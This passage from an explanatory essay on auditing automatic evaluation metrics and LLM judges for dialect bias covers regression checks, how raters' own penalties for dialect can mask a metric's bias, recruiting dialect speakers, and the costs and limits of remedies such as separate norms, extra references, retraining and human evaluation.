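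The slope may also differ between varieties. A metric might score dialect outputs fairly on average but be poor at telling good ones from bad ones. The reward models in Mire and colleagues' study were poor at this when both replies were in AAE. Adding an h × D term to the equation tests whether the slope differs.

#### Checking the ranking of systems

A biased metric may still rank systems correctly if they differ widely in quality or all write in the same variety. The final check is therefore to rank the systems by human ratings and by the metric, and count the pairs whose order differs.

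Some reversals occur without any dialect. von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, studied 15 systems that translated Chinese into English in a 2023 competition. They fitted one curve to all the systems together, which converts a score from the metric XCOMET into the human rating expected for it. For each system they then calculated

expected deviation = average rating predicted by the curve − average rating from people.

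A positive value means that the metric overrates the system. The values ranged from −0.82 for the system people rated highest to +2.00 for the one they rated lowest, a spread of 2.8 points. The human averages covered only 4.5 points, from −2.1 to −6.6. XCOMET swapped the top two systems and moved the worst one from 15th place to 12th, although its scores for single sentences agreed with human ratings better than those of any other metric in the competition.

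An auditor can use the same calculation for systems that write in a dialect. If the metric underrates all of them by 2 points while its errors for standard-variety systems are scattered around zero, dialect is a likely cause. One underrated dialect system is weak evidence, since the metric could underrate a standard-variety system just as much by chance.

### When the raters share the metric's norm

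The regression treats human ratings as the true quality of the outputs. Suppose that in the invented example the raters take r points off for dialect, whatever the quality. The penalty that the regression finds is then

0.08 − 0.004r.

| Points that raters take off for dialect | Penalty found by the audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.04, an apparent bias in favour of the dialect |

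If raters deduct 20 points for dialect, the audit will find no bias in the metric. They would rate the dialect system 65 instead of 85, so the ranking check would find nothing wrong either. This is the procedure's main weakness, and it is worst for learned metrics, because a metric that has learned its penalty from raters like these will agree with them almost perfectly.

The matched pairs offer some protection, because the speakers who check them judge only meaning and naturalness. In the example, the pairs would still show a gap of 0.08. If the regression shows none, the difference suggests that the raters deducted 0.08 ÷ 0.004 = 20 points. The auditor can then ask the raters why. They may have found real faults that the pairs lack, or they may have marked "they walking" as bad grammar.

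#### Raters from other dialects

The evidence is mixed on whether people rate their own dialect most accurately. Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, had 22 Arabic speakers label 1,400 sentences as sarcastic or not. The people who wrote the sentences had already said whether they meant them sarcastically, so the answer key did not depend on other raters' opinions. The table gives the F1 for sarcasm. The last row is the score a rater would get by calling every sentence sarcastic, calculated from the number of sarcastic sentences in each dialect.

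| Raters' own dialect | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | Maghrebi text | Modern Standard Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Levantine | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf (one rater) | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Maghrebi | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Always "sarcastic" | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that raters tend to do better on their own dialect, and recommend recruiting native speakers, but their figures give this little support. Native raters had no clear lead on any of the four dialects, and Levantine raters equalled or beat them on the other three. Comparing scores across text dialects is misleading, because a high F1 is easier to get where sarcasm is common, as it was in the Maghrebi sentences. The samples are also small, with only ten sarcastic sentences in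 Gulf Arabic.

The study gives better evidence that people misjudge which dialect they are reading. Egyptian raters recognised 88% of the Egyptian sentences, but they also labelled more than half of the sentences in every other variety as Egyptian. An auditor shouldn't rely on raters to notice that a text is outside their dialect.

Preference for one's own variety is easier to see in the Portuguese and Mandarin translations that Riley and colleagues studied, where error penalties roughly doubled when raters came from the other region. Raters from both regions scored every translation, which showed that raters in Portugal gave penalties about 2 points higher than raters in Brazil, whichever region the translation was for. If each group had rated only its own variety, European Portuguese would have looked about 2 points worse just because its raters were stricter.

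Recent speech studies suggest that the effect of raters' familiarity with an accent depends on what they are asked to judge. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners who heard real recordings in several English accents gave speakers with their own accent higher marks for voice or accent similarity, but not for naturalness. In the study of Japanese-accented English, native English raters' naturalness scores were more closely linked to accent than Japanese raters' scores were when the instructions asked how human the speech sounded. Both studies concern accents, so they provide little evidence about how raters treat dialect grammar.

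#### What recruiting speakers can fix

An audit needs speakers of the dialect, who can tell that "he be working" describes a habit, recognise that an odd-looking spelling is a common one, and notice when a model has invented a dialect form.

Speakers of the same dialect may not agree about what is good. The AAE speakers who checked web texts for Deas and colleagues agreed well on whether a text contained AAE (kappa 0.75). They agreed much less on whether it was appropriate for a language model to produce the text (kappa 0.19), and kappa was about zero on whether the text reinforced stereotypes. Adding more speakers would make the average more precise but wouldn't settle a disagreement about values.

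Speakers who learned at school that their dialect is incorrect may also mark it down. Recruiting them may reduce r in the equation above, but doesn't remove it. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, discussed below, cites a study in which annotators were more lenient about possible hate speech in their native dialect. Leniency alone doesn't show whether they understood harmless phrases better or excused real abuse.

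Small panels have their own biases. Five of the six annotators in Painter and colleagues' study were men. Aepli and colleagues found no professional translators for Swiss German, so they recruited people who had worked on similar projects and relied on them to describe their own dialect. The raters were 23 to 30 years old, and the reference translators were 35 to 40. Older speakers might have judged some words and spellings differently.

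Auditors can rely less on raters' norms by asking questions with factual answers. After reading a translation, a speaker could answer "Did the staff receive treatment or punishment?" A rater who dislikes the spelling can still answer correctly, so the result measures whether the translation conveyed the meaning. It doesn't measure style, which isn't needed to audit a metric for meaning.

Auditors can also save speakers' time by showing them only the texts that require their knowledge of the dialect. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) proposes using software to estimate how dialectal each sentence is, then sending strongly dialectal sentences to native speakers of the dialect and sentences close to Modern Standard Arabic to speakers of any dialect. This is sensible for large labelling projects, but in a bias audit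 the software's mistakes could send a valid dialect sentence to someone who misreads it.

### Comparing the remedies

If the audit finds a bias, there are four main remedies:

| Remedy | Main cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Separate norms for each variety | The pairs from the audit | Corrects the average, not each text |
| More references | New human texts for every test item | Helps only metrics that use references |
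| Retraining the metric | Dialect text, computing and a new audit | May make other languages worse |
| Human evaluation | Raters for every new system | Raters' own norms, and noise |

**Separate norms** are the easiest fix to apply. In the invented example, adding 0.08 to every dialect score raises the dialect system to 0.84, above the standard system's 0.80. The size of the correction has to be estimated from matched pairs, because giving both varieties the same average score would also erase any real difference in quality. A fixed bonus is too large for a text with one dialect feature and too small for a text with ten, and a system could earn it by adding a single "ain't". Nor does the bonus fix a metric that doesn't score good dialect text above bad.

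Adding references raises the cost, because someone has to write one for each item in each variety. Riley and colleagues needed 14 professional translators for two varieties each of Portuguese and Mandarin. Dialects without fixed spelling would need too many references. The new references also have to follow a different norm from the old ones. A second reference that follows the same style guide as the first, like the two Rev transcripts that Heuser and colleagues compared, adds little protection against a rule that favours SAE grammar.

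Retraining a metric takes more expertise but can help across many test sets. Aepli and colleagues found that extra Swiss German training moderately improved their reference-based metric and had a larger effect on a metric without references. The share of system pairs that the second metric put in the right order rose from 64% to 84%, and to 90% with added typing errors. It still passed only about 30% of the tests that compared a new spelling with a change in meaning, so it was good enough to rank those systems but not to judge single sentences. Retraining on ratings from people who mark the dialect down would build the bias in again.

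Human evaluation avoids the metric's bias, but it has to be repeated and paid for with each new system. If three people rate 200 outputs from each of two systems, they make 1,200 ratings. Painter and colleagues expected their annotators to make 100 judgements in under two hours. At 50 an hour, the 1,200 ratings would take 24 hours and cost 720 Swiss francs at the 30 francs an hour that Aepli and colleagues paid. Most companies can afford this, though they may have more trouble finding the speakers.

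*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) points out that smaller differences take many more sentences to detect. If the rating differences between two systems have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point gap takes about 50 sentences to detect, and a 2-point gap takes more than 1,200. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) describe human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and metrics as biased but consistent. They found that metrics can pick the better system more reliably than people when there are few ratings or the systems are close in quality.

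That advantage disappears when one system writes in the dialect and the other in the standard. More test sentences make the metric's average more precise but do not reduce the 20-point penalty. Wei and Jia's description of human ratings also fails if the raters penalise the dialect. It makes sense to use the metric to compare systems that write in the same variety, if the audit shows it can tell good dialect text from bad, and to use speakers for comparisons between varieties.

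Developers can also combine human ratings with metric scores. Von Däniken and colleagues describe a 2018 method that uses people's ratings of some outputs to correct the metric's scores for all of them. The method corrects each system's scores separately, so a constant penalty for dialect cancels out. The number of ratings needed depends on how well the metric's scores correlate with them. With a correlation of 0.5, the method needs at best a quarter fewer ratings than ratings alone would for the same precision.

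Some teams have no raters. *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), which adapted language models to translate into Hutsul, a dialect of Ukrainian, used an LLM judge's scores as its main measure because human evaluation was not possible. It also reported BLEU and other metrics, which was useful, but none of these scores can show whether the judge can assess Hutsul reliably. Adding more judges might not help, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. At Painter and colleagues' pace, one speaker could check 200 of the judge's verdicts in about four hours. That sample is too small to rank two systems of similar quality, but large enough to find out whether the judge regularly rejects good Hutsul.
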